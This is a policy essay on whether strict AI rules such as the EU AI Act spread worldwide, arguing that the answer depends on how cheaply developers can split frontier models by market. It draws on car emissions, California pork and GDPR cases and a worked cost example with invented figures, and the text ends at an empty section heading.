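# Can a frontier AI model be split by market? Single training runs and the global reach of the strictest rules

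## How a strict rule can spread without a treaty

Regulatory competition theory is about how one government's rules affect another's when goods, money and companies can cross borders. According to part of the theory, a strict rule in a large market can take effect worldwide, without a treaty or foreign law, because companies find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to make a second version of their product. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, look like a natural case because a developer trains each one once, at great cost, and then sells access to it in many countries. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which puts duties on the providers of such models, and other governments have been writing rules of their own. Whether the strictest rules reach every user of a model, or only users in the places that made them, depends largely on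 how easily the developer can split the model by market.

### The race to the bottom and the California effect

The older prediction was that competition between governments would weaken rules. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, trace it to American company law. A company may take its legal charter from any US state and do business in all of them, so states that wanted the income from charters relaxed their requirements. Delaware won that contest with rules that suit managers, and its leniency limited how strict other states could be. Critics of globalisation applied the same reasoning to countries. They argued that if factories and capital can move freely, a government that wants to keep them has to join a race to the bottom, loosening its labour and environmental laws and forcing its neighbours to do the same.

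By 2002 the evidence mostly contradicted this prediction, at least for environmental rules. Studies found that strict environmental law had little effect on where firms built their plants. Air quality in the big cities of China, Brazil and Mexico had improved after decades in which capital became more mobile. Vogel and Kagan caution that a government might still hold back from rules its citizens want because it fears losing business, and that it is hard to measure laws nobody passed.

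David Vogel, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can push standards upward. He named this the California effect, after the state that led on car exhaust limits. When a large, rich market sets a strict standard, foreign firms that want to sell there redesign their products to meet it. Those firms then have a reason to want the same standard at home, because it lets them produce in larger runs and forces rivals who never exported to pay to catch up.

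Vogel acknowledged that the effect works mainly for standards on a product, and much less for standards on how a firm makes it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf illustrated this with steel. Steel from a dirty furnace looks and performs exactly like steel from a clean one, so a strict air-pollution law in a foreign buyer's country gives the steelmaker no reason to change. Cost also matters. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States kept its own rules and lost an important export market.

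Statistical tests give mixed results. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what US states' pollution controls cost between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Their measure covers pollution control generally, including at factories, where Vogel's mechanism should not operate, so the result limits the theory more than it refutes it. Labour rights are a harder case for the distinction between product and process, because they concern how goods are made, yet Brian Greenhill and co-authors found that trade can pull them upward. A country's labour rights depended much more on the labour rights of its trading partners than on how much it traded.

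### Five conditions for the Brussels Effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea from American states to the world economy. She argued that the EU sets global standards for many goods through market forces alone, without needing cooperation from international institutions or other governments. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions that any government must meet to do the same.

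For a strict rule to spread without a treaty, the government that sets it needs a large market. Its size matters relative to a firm's sales at home and elsewhere, since a firm with good alternatives can leave. The government also needs regulatory capacity, which means officials who understand the industry and the power to fine a firm or exclude it from the market. It must also want strict rules. A firm that wants to sell in every market must meet the strictest standard, which usually satisfies the laxer ones too.

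That reasoning is harder to apply when one government is stricter on one point and a second government is stricter on another. Bradford notes that a firm unable to separate its markets may then have to follow a combination of rules tougher than any single regulator asked for. The legal scholar Marco Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that the AI Act is the strictest law on every point. The EU has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may well go further, and a company that complied with the Act would still have to do more to comply with their laws.

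Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule must apply to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that will not move to escape it. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of their cosmetics. Capital is much more mobile, so an EU tax on financial transactions could push trading to financial centres outside the EU.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung apply the theory to the EU's draft AI law and add the precondition that the same firms must sell both inside and outside the strict market. EU chemicals law spread abroad because the chemical industry is global, but EU rules for metals did not, because most metal firms sell within one region. AI resembles chemicals in this respect, since multinational companies dominate the AI industry.

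Market size, capacity, strictness and inelastic targets together give a government power over foreign firms that sell on its territory. In Bradford's theory, the government's rule spreads beyond that territory only if non-divisibility also holds, meaning that making separate versions for separate markets is impossible or costs more than applying the strictest rule everywhere. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she said that this condition is the most important analytically because it explains why firms follow one rule globally in some cases and take advantage of laxer rules in others.

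Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. It is legal when the law makes it impossible to do something in only one place. In 2001 General Electric wanted to buy Honeywell, another American company, for $42 billion. The US authorities had cleared the deal, but the European Commission prohibited it. This ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Non-divisibility is technical when a firm cannot separate its operations by market even if it wants to. Bradford's example is Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe and so adjusted its practices worldwide to the European standard.

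In the economic kind, the firm could make two versions but would lose money doing it. After the EU adopted REACH, its chemicals regulation, Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would comply, wherever it was sold. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

Technical and economic indivisibility overlap. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, as Bradford describes it, airlines had to buy permits for the whole of any flight that landed at a European airport. A plane from San Francisco to London could in principle stop on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg that counted, but the journey would take longer and passengers would value it less. Farming offers a closer parallel to AI. Patrin (2021), reviewing Bradford's 2020 book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, points out that food is often easy to split by market because companies already customise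 it for different national tastes. Genetically modified crops are harder to split. A farmer who wants to grow both modified and unmodified varieties has to keep fields, equipment, storage and shipping separate from the day of planting. Separating them this early is expensive, and some American farmers decided to grow only varieties that the EU had approved.

Firms may also choose not to split a product even when they could. Some want a uniform global brand, and some do not want to tell customers outside Europe that their interests count for less than those of Europeans.

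However, new technology can make it possible to divide products that were once indivisible. A 2020 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that geo-blocking would let technology companies withhold content prohibited by EU rules from European customers alone, and that such tools would gradually shrink the EU's influence. Bradford had largely accepted the premise six years earlier, when she wrote that technical barriers give companies a reason to develop products that divide more easily. A claim that a product is non-divisible can therefore go out of date as technology changes.

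### De facto and de jure effects, and the firm's three choices

The de facto effect occurs when companies choose to follow a jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it. Patrin saw this as a consultant in Brussels, when she used to travel to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation and they built the European requirements into their production plans. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law, which is called the de jure effect.

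Bradford argues that strict rules spread from companies to governments through lobbying. Once exporters have paid to meet the EU's standard, they want their home government to impose it on their domestic competitors. This seems to happen less often with European rules than she suggests. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, it is common for American and Californian regulation, but researchers have demonstrated it for only one EU measure, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. Governments may also copy EU law because they find the text a useful template, or because the EU presses for it in trade talks and standards bodies.

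A law can also apply directly to companies abroad, which people often confuse with the Brussels Effect. Almada gives the example of Article 2 of the AI Act, which covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used there. A Texan company that changes its system because the Act applies to it is obeying the law. The de facto Brussels Effect would begin only if the company made the same change for customers in a country where the Act does not apply, such as Brazil.

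A firm facing a strict rule in one market has three choices. It can comply everywhere, leave the market, or split the product by offering a compliant version where the rule applies and a different version elsewhere, which the literature calls differentiation. Siegmann and Anderljung draw this as a decision tree in which the firm first decides whether to stay and then whether to sell one version or two. They add that in practice firms make both decisions at once, weighing the costs of each option against the sales it would bring in. The rule spreads abroad only if the firm complies everywhere, because a firm that splits its product can obey the strict law without changing what it sells in other countries.

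### How developers make and serve a frontier model

A frontier model consists of weights, many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its developer sets them in stages. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model predicts what comes next in very large amounts of text and other data, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by training it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever earned a high score. The German news site heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

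The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when post-training teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. To serve the public, the developer copies the finished weights onto machines in data centres, at almost no cost per copy. Questions from Lyon and Lagos can go to identical copies. Each question also passes through software that the developer can change without retraining the model, including the developer's standing instructions, the screening programs, the account system and the settings that decide which features a user sees.

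A developer can pretrain a frontier model once and still serve different versions of it in different markets. A second pretraining run for one market could cost as much as the first, but copying the existing weights costs next to nothing. The developer can then post-train the same pretrained model twice, put different instructions and filters around identical weights, or withhold a feature in one country. Films are also expensive to make and cheap to copy, and Bradford counts DVDs among the divisible products because distributors used region codes to set different release dates, content and prices in different parts of the world.

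Whether a company can limit compliance to one market probably depends on the rule. A restriction on training data affects the weights, and every copy of the model inherits the result. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine may need only a notice at the start of the conversation, which a company can show to European users alone. Siegmann and Anderljung made a similar distinction in 2022, before the AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models. They expected a de facto effect for some of these models, depending partly on whether compliance required changes as far back as pretraining.

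## What firms did with cars, pork and websites

American carmakers, pork producers and websites have all faced strict rules that covered only part of their market. Each had to decide whether to make a separate version for that part, and their choices show how far Bradford's condition of non-divisibility holds in practice.

### California cars and 49-state cars

US federal law bars every state except California from setting its own exhaust limits for new cars. California may set stricter limits if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states can either adopt California's limits or keep the federal ones. For many years carmakers responded by selling a cleaner version of a model in California and a "49-state" version everywhere else.

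This does not fit the popular account of the California effect, in which carmakers build every car to California's standard because one design is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that Vogel himself never made this argument about costs, since his argument was about lobbying.

Carmakers could afford to make two versions partly because the versions differed in few parts. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, carmakers met successive limits by installing new kinds of catalytic converter. In tests in the late 1990s, the board fitted five recent passenger cars with better catalysts and adjusted the air injection, oxygen sensors and ignition timing, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). All five then met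 limits the board was still only proposing. A manufacturer could presumably keep one body and one basic engine, and separate the two versions late in production.

Carmakers could also control where each version went. Nobody may sell a new car in California or bring one into the state without proof that it meets California's limits, and the penalty is $5,000 per vehicle. Because owners have to register their cars, the state can check. Lawn and garden equipment isn't registered, so inspectors can catch the wrong version only in stores.

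A second version still cost money. Companies had to design and certify it, hold larger stocks and get the right cars to the right states. General Motors told the National Research Council that it employed full-time staff to ensure its sales in individual states met the required average. Honda complained that dealers swapped cars across state lines, so it certified some models to both standards. The council's committee asked manufacturers for figures, but they would not provide them, so the cost of the second version is unknown.

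The savings from leaving off the stricter controls are better documented. Before California's low-emission programme took effect in 1994, the state's regulator expected it to add $170 to the cost of an average car, while an industry-side estimate was $788. Once the cars were in production, the regulator put the figure at $120. At that rate, a company selling a million cars a year outside California would save $120 million a year by selling the weaker version in those markets. A second version was worthwhile if it cost less than that to design, certify and distribute.

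Accounts conflict on whether carmakers built one version of a car or two. According to BimmerLife, a magazine for car enthusiasts, Ford sold cars such as the Focus in a cleaner version and a cheaper one, because even small savings per car add up in mass production. A spokeswoman for California's regulator told HowStuffWorks that meeting the state's standards everywhere was cheaper than making two engines, because the state bought 11% of new cars. She added that Japanese companies tended to comply first while others went to court, so the practice probably varied by manufacturer.

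Manufacturers began to move towards one version when other states started to copy California. In 1991 a group of northeastern states pledged to adopt its standards, and by 1993 Massachusetts, New York and Maine had done so. That autumn the manufacturers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in all 49 other states if the northeastern states gave up California's programme. The EPA completed the agreement in 1998, and the cleaner cars reached most of the Northeast in 1999 and the rest of the country in 2001. New federal limits then came close to California's from the 2004 model year, leaving manufacturers little reason to build two versions.

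The National Research Council concluded from this deal that having to meet two standards places a substantial burden on manufacturers. That is probably right, but the manufacturers had another motive. California's programme included a mandate for zero-emission vehicles, which originally required 2% of the vehicles a large manufacturer sold in the state to produce no exhaust from 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. Only battery cars could qualify at first, and in 2000 the regulator estimated that one fit for the motorway would cost about $20,000 more than a conventional car. The manufacturers particularly wanted to keep this mandate out of the Northeast, and they were willing to accept the cheaper part of California's rules across the country in exchange for a voluntary programme that did not include it.

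Some cars did spread without any agreement. Maine did not adopt the zero-emission mandate, but its neighbours did, and manufacturers also sold Maine some of the very clean cars designed to meet it. Supplying the whole region was easier than treating one small state separately.

By 2019 California and about a dozen states that followed its emissions rules accounted for roughly a third of American car sales. The Stanford University publication & the West wrote that California's rules had become the de facto national standard and that carmakers did not design cars for different ones. That July, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW signed agreements with California to keep cutting emissions through the 2026 model year. Two months later President Trump announced that he was revoking the state's authority to set its own rules. CBT News, a car-trade publication, explains the agreements as a way to avoid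 designing cars for two sets of rules.

California's authority to regulate vehicle emissions is again in dispute. In 2026 the EPA sent Congress four waivers, covering cars, trucks and garden equipment, for possible repeal. On September 2 a federal judge in Washington blocked the move, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. If the administration succeeded, California would be indefinitely barred from regulating exhaust emissions, even if a later president wanted to allow it. The legal question is whether the waivers are rules, which Congress can cancel through a special procedure, or orders, which it generally cannot. The EPA had relabelled them as rules. The judge found that California would probably win, according to Mindock (2026) in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*. Her injunction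 is preliminary, and the administration is also attacking the state's powers in other ways.

### Pork and Proposition 12

Proposition 12, a law that California voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in the state of whole pork meat from breeding pigs kept in cruel confinement, or from their immediate offspring. Confinement is cruel if the pig cannot lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs or turn around freely, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Most pork comes from the offspring, so sellers have to know how farmers housed the mother.

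California imports nearly all its pork, and producers elsewhere sued, arguing that the law in effect regulated farms across the country. A slaughterhouse cuts up one pig and sells the parts in many states. If any of those cuts is to be sold in California, the farmer must have given the pig's mother the extra space the law requires. The producer then bears the extra cost on every cut but can expect to recover it only on those sold in California.

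Although a single pig cannot be raised to two standards, the pork industry may still be able to divide its production. California needs only enough compliant pigs to meet its own demand. A meat company can contract with some farms to meet the state's standard, slaughter those pigs separately and track the meat, while its other farms carry on as before. Some of the spending on compliance is wasted, because hams from a pig raised to California's standard may be sold in Ohio at the ordinary price. The pigs and their meat must also be handled separately all the way from the farm, much as genetically modified crops are.

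Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, described the producers' options in similar terms. They could give all their pigs the space that California required, separate their operations so that only compliant pork went to California, or stop selling in the state. These match the three choices in Siegmann and Anderljung's decision tree. *Ross* does not establish how many producers took each option. The lower courts had dismissed the suit before trial, so the judges considered only the producers' allegations, and nobody had to prove how much of the supply could be kept separate or already was.

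The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The producers had relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from unduly restricting trade with other states. They argued that a law should be almost automatically invalid if it controlled business beyond the state's borders, but the court rejected that rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), no automatic rule bars a state law that affects people elsewhere, provided that it does not discriminate against them.

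The dissenters disagreed mainly about the size of the burden. According to a summary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, Chief Justice Roberts thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. He would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether they had a valid claim under a test that weighs such burdens against a law's local benefits. Justice Kavanaugh largely agreed, and suggested that laws like Proposition 12 might also conflict with other parts of the Constitution. An American state may therefore set conditions on what people sell there, even if the industry's structure spreads the effects far beyond its borders. A future challenge with better evidence or a different legal basis could still succeed.

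### Websites and European privacy rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have it corrected or erased, and to take a copy to a competing service (portability). It generally does not cover an American company's dealings with customers in America. Google and Facebook nevertheless announced new privacy terms for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof that treating Europeans differently was too difficult or expensive.

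Frankenreiter tested whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites roughly once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular American sites run from outside the EU, and he took care to obtain the version an American visitor would see. The rest were sites for German or British users and served as a comparison.

In the two weeks around the date the law took effect, new text made up almost 20% of the average American policy. However, 37% of the American sites added nothing between April and July 2018, and only 18% rewrote as much as Google and Facebook did. Frankenreiter could directly compare the American and European policies of 67 services. About half of them had added noticeably more text to the European version. Amazon, for example, rewrote the policies on its European sites and left its American one unchanged.

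New text in a privacy policy does not necessarily give the reader new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but introduced the list of rights with a phrase that limited them to users in Europe. To catch cases like this, Frankenreiter used a hand-coded sample that included 150 of the American sites, comparing each site's policy from April 2018 with its policy from October. Coders checked nine of the GDPR's requirements, of which seven were user rights and two concerned the company's legal grounds for collecting data.

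| American sites in October 2018 (150 sites) | Terms for US users | Terms for EU users |
|---|---|---|
| Sites meeting more than half of the nine requirements | 10 | 52 |
| Average number of requirements met | 1.23 | 2.98 |

Fifty-eight of the 150 policies gave Europeans better terms than Americans. Forty-four sites had improved their terms for Americans since April, usually slightly, and ten had made them worse.

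A minority of companies did extend the new rights to everyone, and Frankenreiter examined whether the cost of separating users could explain it. If cost were the reason, uniform terms should be most common among small sites, which have less revenue to cover the fixed cost of running two systems, and among sites with many European visitors. He looked at the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. In his model, a shopping site with about 22 million monthly visits has a 24% chance of uniform terms, and one with 113 million has a 40% chance. A dating site with about 22 million monthly visits has an 81% chance.

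Dating sites do not seem to find it especially hard to tell Europeans from Americans, but their customers have strong reasons to care about privacy. Frankenreiter therefore thinks customer demand explains much of the pattern. The largest companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that no new privacy law was needed. These explanations are tentative because the study covered only 70 sites, but they matter for how long a de facto effect lasts, since a company that extends a right by choice can easily take it back. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data. By January 2019 it promised complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

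Siegmann and Anderljung nevertheless write that the GDPR gave companies a reason to change products they offered in several countries outside the EU. This is compatible with Frankenreiter's results, because a company can offer everyone the parts of the GDPR that are cheap or popular and keep the rest for Europeans. Carmakers had done much the same when they offered cleaner petrol cars nationwide and tried to confine the electric-car mandate to California.

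### Early rules, late rules and knowing the buyer

The rules for cars and pork apply at different stages of production. California's exhaust limits apply to the finished car, and a manufacturer can meet them by fitting different parts near the end of production. Proposition 12 applies to how a farmer houses a sow before her piglets are born, so a producer cannot make the pork compliant later.

Vogel expected rules about production to have little influence abroad, but California avoided this limit by making the farmer's methods a condition of sale. Splitting is harder because compliant and non-compliant chops look the same, so a company that sells both has to keep them apart and keep records from the farm onwards.

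Most GDPR rights take effect only when a user makes a request, so a company can erase the data of someone in Lyon and refuse the same request from Ohio. Other parts of the law affect how a company builds its site, and these seem to have spread further. Frankenreiter cites work by Christian Peukert and co-authors, who found that after the GDPR, websites cut back on services from outside companies even where the law did not apply. His own study relied on privacy policies, which often do not mention such changes, so it could not detect them and may understate how much the GDPR affected Americans.

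The seller also has to know which rule applies to each buyer. Registration makes this fairly easy for cars. Websites can estimate a visitor's location, and those that take payments or deliver goods also have an address. A meat company knows which of its customers are in California, but it has difficulty knowing which pig the meat came from.

A rule that affects an early stage of production does not always spread to other markets. Electric cars differ from petrol cars from the first stages of design, yet manufacturers sold them only where they were required to, because selling them everywhere would have cost far more. Pork producers can also separate their supply early, by using different farms for different markets.

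Some requirements for a frontier model would apply early in production, as Proposition 12 does, because a developer chooses the training data long before anyone uses the model. The developer can apply other requirements later, when it serves each user individually, as a website does. But splitting a model early is more expensive than the comparison with pork suggests. A meat company that needs compliant pigs for a tenth of its customers can convert roughly a tenth of its farms, whereas a second pretraining run costs the same however few people use the resulting model.

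## The cost comparison a developer faces

A developer could pretrain a second model for customers outside the EU. Whether a frontier model can be split by market therefore depends less on technical feasibility than on whether the second version would earn back its cost. Siegmann and Anderljung express this as an inequality whose terms a developer could in principle estimate.

### What goes into the comparison

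Suppose the developer has decided to stay in the EU and has a version that meets EU rules. It still has to choose what to sell everywhere else. It will sell the compliant version worldwide if the following holds:

> outside revenue from the compliant version − its variable compliance cost
>
> ≥
>
> outside revenue from the laxer version − its variable compliance cost − other countries' fixed compliance cost − duplication cost − identification cost

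Outside revenue is what customers outside the strict market pay. The compliant version may bring in less because it costs more, runs more slowly or lacks a feature.

Variable compliance cost grows with the number of customers. Social media companies, for example, employ people to review posts. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 reviewers, according to a 2021 report. Unless software takes over the work, a company with twice as many users needs almost twice as many reviewers. Requiring people to oversee an AI system could have a similar effect. Fixed compliance cost does not depend on the number of customers. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Once the company has the system for Europe, extending it to other countries would probably cost little more.

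The developer pays the EU's fixed compliance cost whatever it sells elsewhere, so that cost is on neither side of the inequality. Other countries' fixed costs count only against the laxer version, because Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a version lawful in the EU is lawful everywhere. Fixed costs include the tests and paperwork that show a product complies, which a company can more easily reuse abroad if it sells the same product there.

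For a small market, a separate set of tests may not be worth the money. The UK introduced its own conformity mark to replace the European one, but many firms did not want a second assessment just for British customers. According to *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, from the think tank Centre for European Reform, this was a large part of why the government had to keep accepting the European mark for most products.

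Duplication cost is the extra cost of building and maintaining a second version. Identification cost is the cost of establishing which rules apply to a given user, including the cost of mistakes. How much a company should spend on identification depends on the penalty for getting it wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung expected identification cost to be low and mostly fixed because they thought regulators would accept a good-faith effort, such as offering the compliant version in European app stores. They wrote before the AI Act was final, and stricter enforcement than they expected would raise this cost.

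The inequality is easier to use when rearranged. By splitting, the developer keeps the outside revenue it would have lost through compliance and avoids the extra variable cost. It should split if this gain exceeds the sum of duplication cost, identification cost and other countries' fixed compliance cost.

### Early and late forks

The cost of duplication depends mainly on when in development the two versions separate, a point called the fork. An early fork changes the data or the pretraining, so the developer has to repeat most of the later work for each version. A late fork changes only settings or the interface, so the two versions share almost everything. Siegmann and Anderljung (2023), in *The Brussels Effect and AI*, add that an early fork may require maintaining two technology stacks, meaning two full sets of models and supporting software.

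An early fork also reduces economies of scale. AI companies can often use customer data to improve a product, but a company with two separate models may learn less from each group of customers. It also has to divide its engineers and computing capacity between the two models.

Some rules leave little choice about where to fork. If a law requires representative training data, a developer whose data falls short may have to collect more and train again, whereas a rule requiring a chatbot notice always allows a late fork. Other rules can be met at several stages. A developer might make a system less discriminatory by training it on different data, or by adjusting the finished model if that works well enough. It would normally choose the latest fork the regulator accepts, so better methods for adjusting trained models could make the same rule easier to confine to one market.

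Siegmann and Anderljung use Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, as their example of a late fork. In 2018 the EU adopted a revised regulation on assisted steering, and the following year Tesla sent a software update to Model S and Model X cars in most of Europe. According to Electrek's *Tesla nerfs Autopilot in Europe due to new regulations*, the update limited how far Autopilot could turn the steering wheel, so the car might not complete a sharp bend. Automatic lane changes also had to begin within five seconds of the driver signalling. Tesla confirmed that it made the changes to comply with the regulation, and it did not change its cars in other parts of the world.

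European and American Teslas still differ. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a newer system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, which takes over many driving tasks while the driver stays responsible. RDW warns that the European and American versions are not comparable because they run different software. In November it approved Tesla's request to let the European version exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The American version has a "Mad Max" mode that sometimes drives far above the limit, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

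The Dutch authority RDW examined FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half before approving it, which must have been expensive for Tesla. This expense is not a duplication cost, however, because Tesla would have needed European approval even if it had sold the European version everywhere. In that case, American drivers might have had to wait for RDW too.

Two versions can also differ a little or a lot. In a model of international trade by Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2020), a firm adapts its product to the tastes of each market, and its fixed costs rise with the difference between the versions. Such a firm has a reason to keep only the differences that earn more than they cost. A developer might do as the carmakers did, following the expensive parts of a strict rule only in the strict market and the rest everywhere.

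### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects a model to earn $10 billion outside the EU while it is on sale. If the developer sold the EU-compliant version there, it would lose 1% of that revenue, or $100 million, and pay an extra $20 million in variable compliance costs. Selling a separate version outside the EU would therefore leave it $120 million better off, before the cost of the split.

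The cost of splitting a model by market depends on the stage at which the versions diverge. Assume that a second pretraining run costs $500 million, separate post-training costs $20 million, and a different setting or notice costs $1 million. Each figure includes identification costs and the fixed cost of complying with other countries' rules.

| Fork | Total cost of splitting | Net result with $10 billion outside revenue | Net result with $50 billion outside revenue |
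|---|---|---|---|
| Second pretraining run | $500 million | −$380 million | +$100 million |
| Separate post-training | $20 million | +$100 million | +$580 million |
| Setting or notice | $1 million | +$119 million | +$599 million |

With $10 billion in outside revenue, the developer would comply everywhere with a rule that required a second pretraining run, but would comply with the other two rules only in the EU. In the last column, revenue and variable cost are both five times as large, so the gain from splitting rises to $600 million, which is enough to cover even a second pretraining run.

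In this example, the gain from splitting is 1.2% of outside revenue, while the cost of a second pretraining run is fixed. The run pays for itself once outside revenue passes about $42 billion. If pretraining had also become five times as expensive, at $2.5 billion, the developer would lose $1.9 billion by splitting. Non-divisibility therefore weakens when revenue grows faster than training cost, so its strength depends heavily on what developers actually spend on training.

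Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a large market outside the EU makes a de facto effect less likely, because a company can spread the fixed cost of a second version over more sales. Growth outside the EU can therefore make this effect less likely even if the EU's share of the world market stays the same.

A developer has to count revenue over the life of one model. If it replaces its model every six months, it has half as long to recover the cost of a second pretraining run as it would if it replaced the model every year. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expect that companies are more likely to sell one version if they replace their products often.

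How much a rule harms the product matters as much as the cost of the fork. With $10 billion in outside revenue, a second pretraining run would be worth its cost if compliance reduced that revenue by more than 4.8%, rather than by 1%. For example, the EU's draft AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting in which people would use them. On a very strict reading, a developer might have had to train its European system only on European data. Such a system could be much less useful elsewhere, so the developer might pay for an early fork rather than sell the European system worldwide.

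The costs of several rules also add up, so five rules that each cost the developer $120 million outside the EU would together justify a $500 million fork, although none would alone. Once the developer has a second model, it can confine later rules to one market much more cheaply. Some companies have already paid part of the cost of splitting their products by market for other reasons. China, India and Indonesia require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, and many global companies already sell a different product in China.

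### Reputation and rivals

Customers may object to a company that keeps a safer product for Europeans. Critics have accused Nestlé of selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies could be especially exposed to such complaints. The press watches them closely, and employees at large technology companies have protested against company decisions. If a double standard cost the developer in the example 1% of its outside revenue, the gain from splitting would fall from $120 million to $20 million, and separate post-training would only break even.

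Some customers may prefer the compliant version. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, treat the EU's conformity mark as a sign of quality. If compliance raised the developer's outside revenue by 1% instead of lowering it, selling the compliant version everywhere would earn $80 million more after the extra variable cost. The developer would then have no reason to split, even if splitting were free. Such demand was also Frankenreiter's main explanation for why some websites extended European privacy rights to everyone.

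Competition can instead favor splitting the model. Outside the EU, a compliant model may compete with laxer models from other developers, including some that do not sell in the EU. If customers can switch easily, the developer might lose 5% of its revenue outside the EU by complying. It would then gain $520 million by splitting, enough to pay for a second pretraining run even at the lower level of revenue.

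A market with only a few large companies may be more favourable to a strict rule, because if they all sell the compliant version, none of them loses customers to a laxer rival. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, which Google, Facebook and other large companies applied worldwide. This is weak evidence for frontier models, since the companies may have had other reasons to use one policy. Such an arrangement may also be unstable, because a company that offers a laxer version while all the others comply could win customers from all of them.

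### Leaving the market

The inequality assumes that the developer stays in the EU. To decide whether to stay, the developer also has to count the EU's fixed compliance cost, which it could avoid by leaving.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, and cited other estimates of 20% and 22%. Large technology companies earn about a quarter of their global revenue in Europe, according to Encompass' *Ignore the nay sayers Brussels will continue to rule the tech world*, which describes leaving as highly unattractive.

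Suppose the developer in the example earns $2.5 billion in the EU, or 20% of its total revenue, and $10 billion elsewhere. Suppose also that half of the EU revenue, $1.25 billion, is left after running costs. If the rule requires a second pretraining run, the developer will instead comply everywhere and give up $120 million outside the EU. It should still stay in the EU as long as the fixed cost of complying there is below $1.13 billion. If separate post-training is enough, splitting costs only $20 million, and the limit rises to $1.23 billion. A cheap way to split therefore makes a company more likely to stay, but the rule then protects only European users.

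A small developer could decide differently. If it earned $25 million in the EU and kept half after running costs, a fixed compliance cost of $20 million would be enough to make it leave. Large companies can also raise their European prices to cover some of the cost if competition is limited and customers have no good substitute.

Developers have other options besides complying or leaving for good. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyzes a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short. Under some combinations of the two, the developer keeps its model closed and accepts the penalty, which leaves both players in the analysis worse off without increasing openness. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer does not release the model at all. Leaving can also be temporary or cover only some products. *Delays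 to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in those markets or withheld them.

### Two simplifications

Siegmann and Anderljung assume that the strict version is lawful everywhere, which simplifies the comparison but may not be true. As Bradford noted, a single version may have to combine the rules of several governments, and the developer then has to include that cost. If two governments' laws conflict, no single version can comply with both, so the developer has to split the model, however expensive that is, or give up one of the markets.

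The worked example also assumes that the developer has no better use for its computing capacity. In practice, the chips that pretrain a second model could be serving customers or training the next model. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in outside revenue could have earned an extra $300 million by using them that way. The real cost of the second pretraining run is then $800 million, more than the $600 million it would gain by splitting, so even at that level of revenue the developer would sell the compliant version everywhere.

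## Splitting a model during training

The worked example used an invented price of $500 million for a second pretraining run. Recent disclosures suggest this is the right order of magnitude for a large frontier model, although many current models probably cost less. Researchers have found ways to train two versions without paying for everything twice, but they have tried these methods only on models far smaller than frontier models.

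### What a second run would cost

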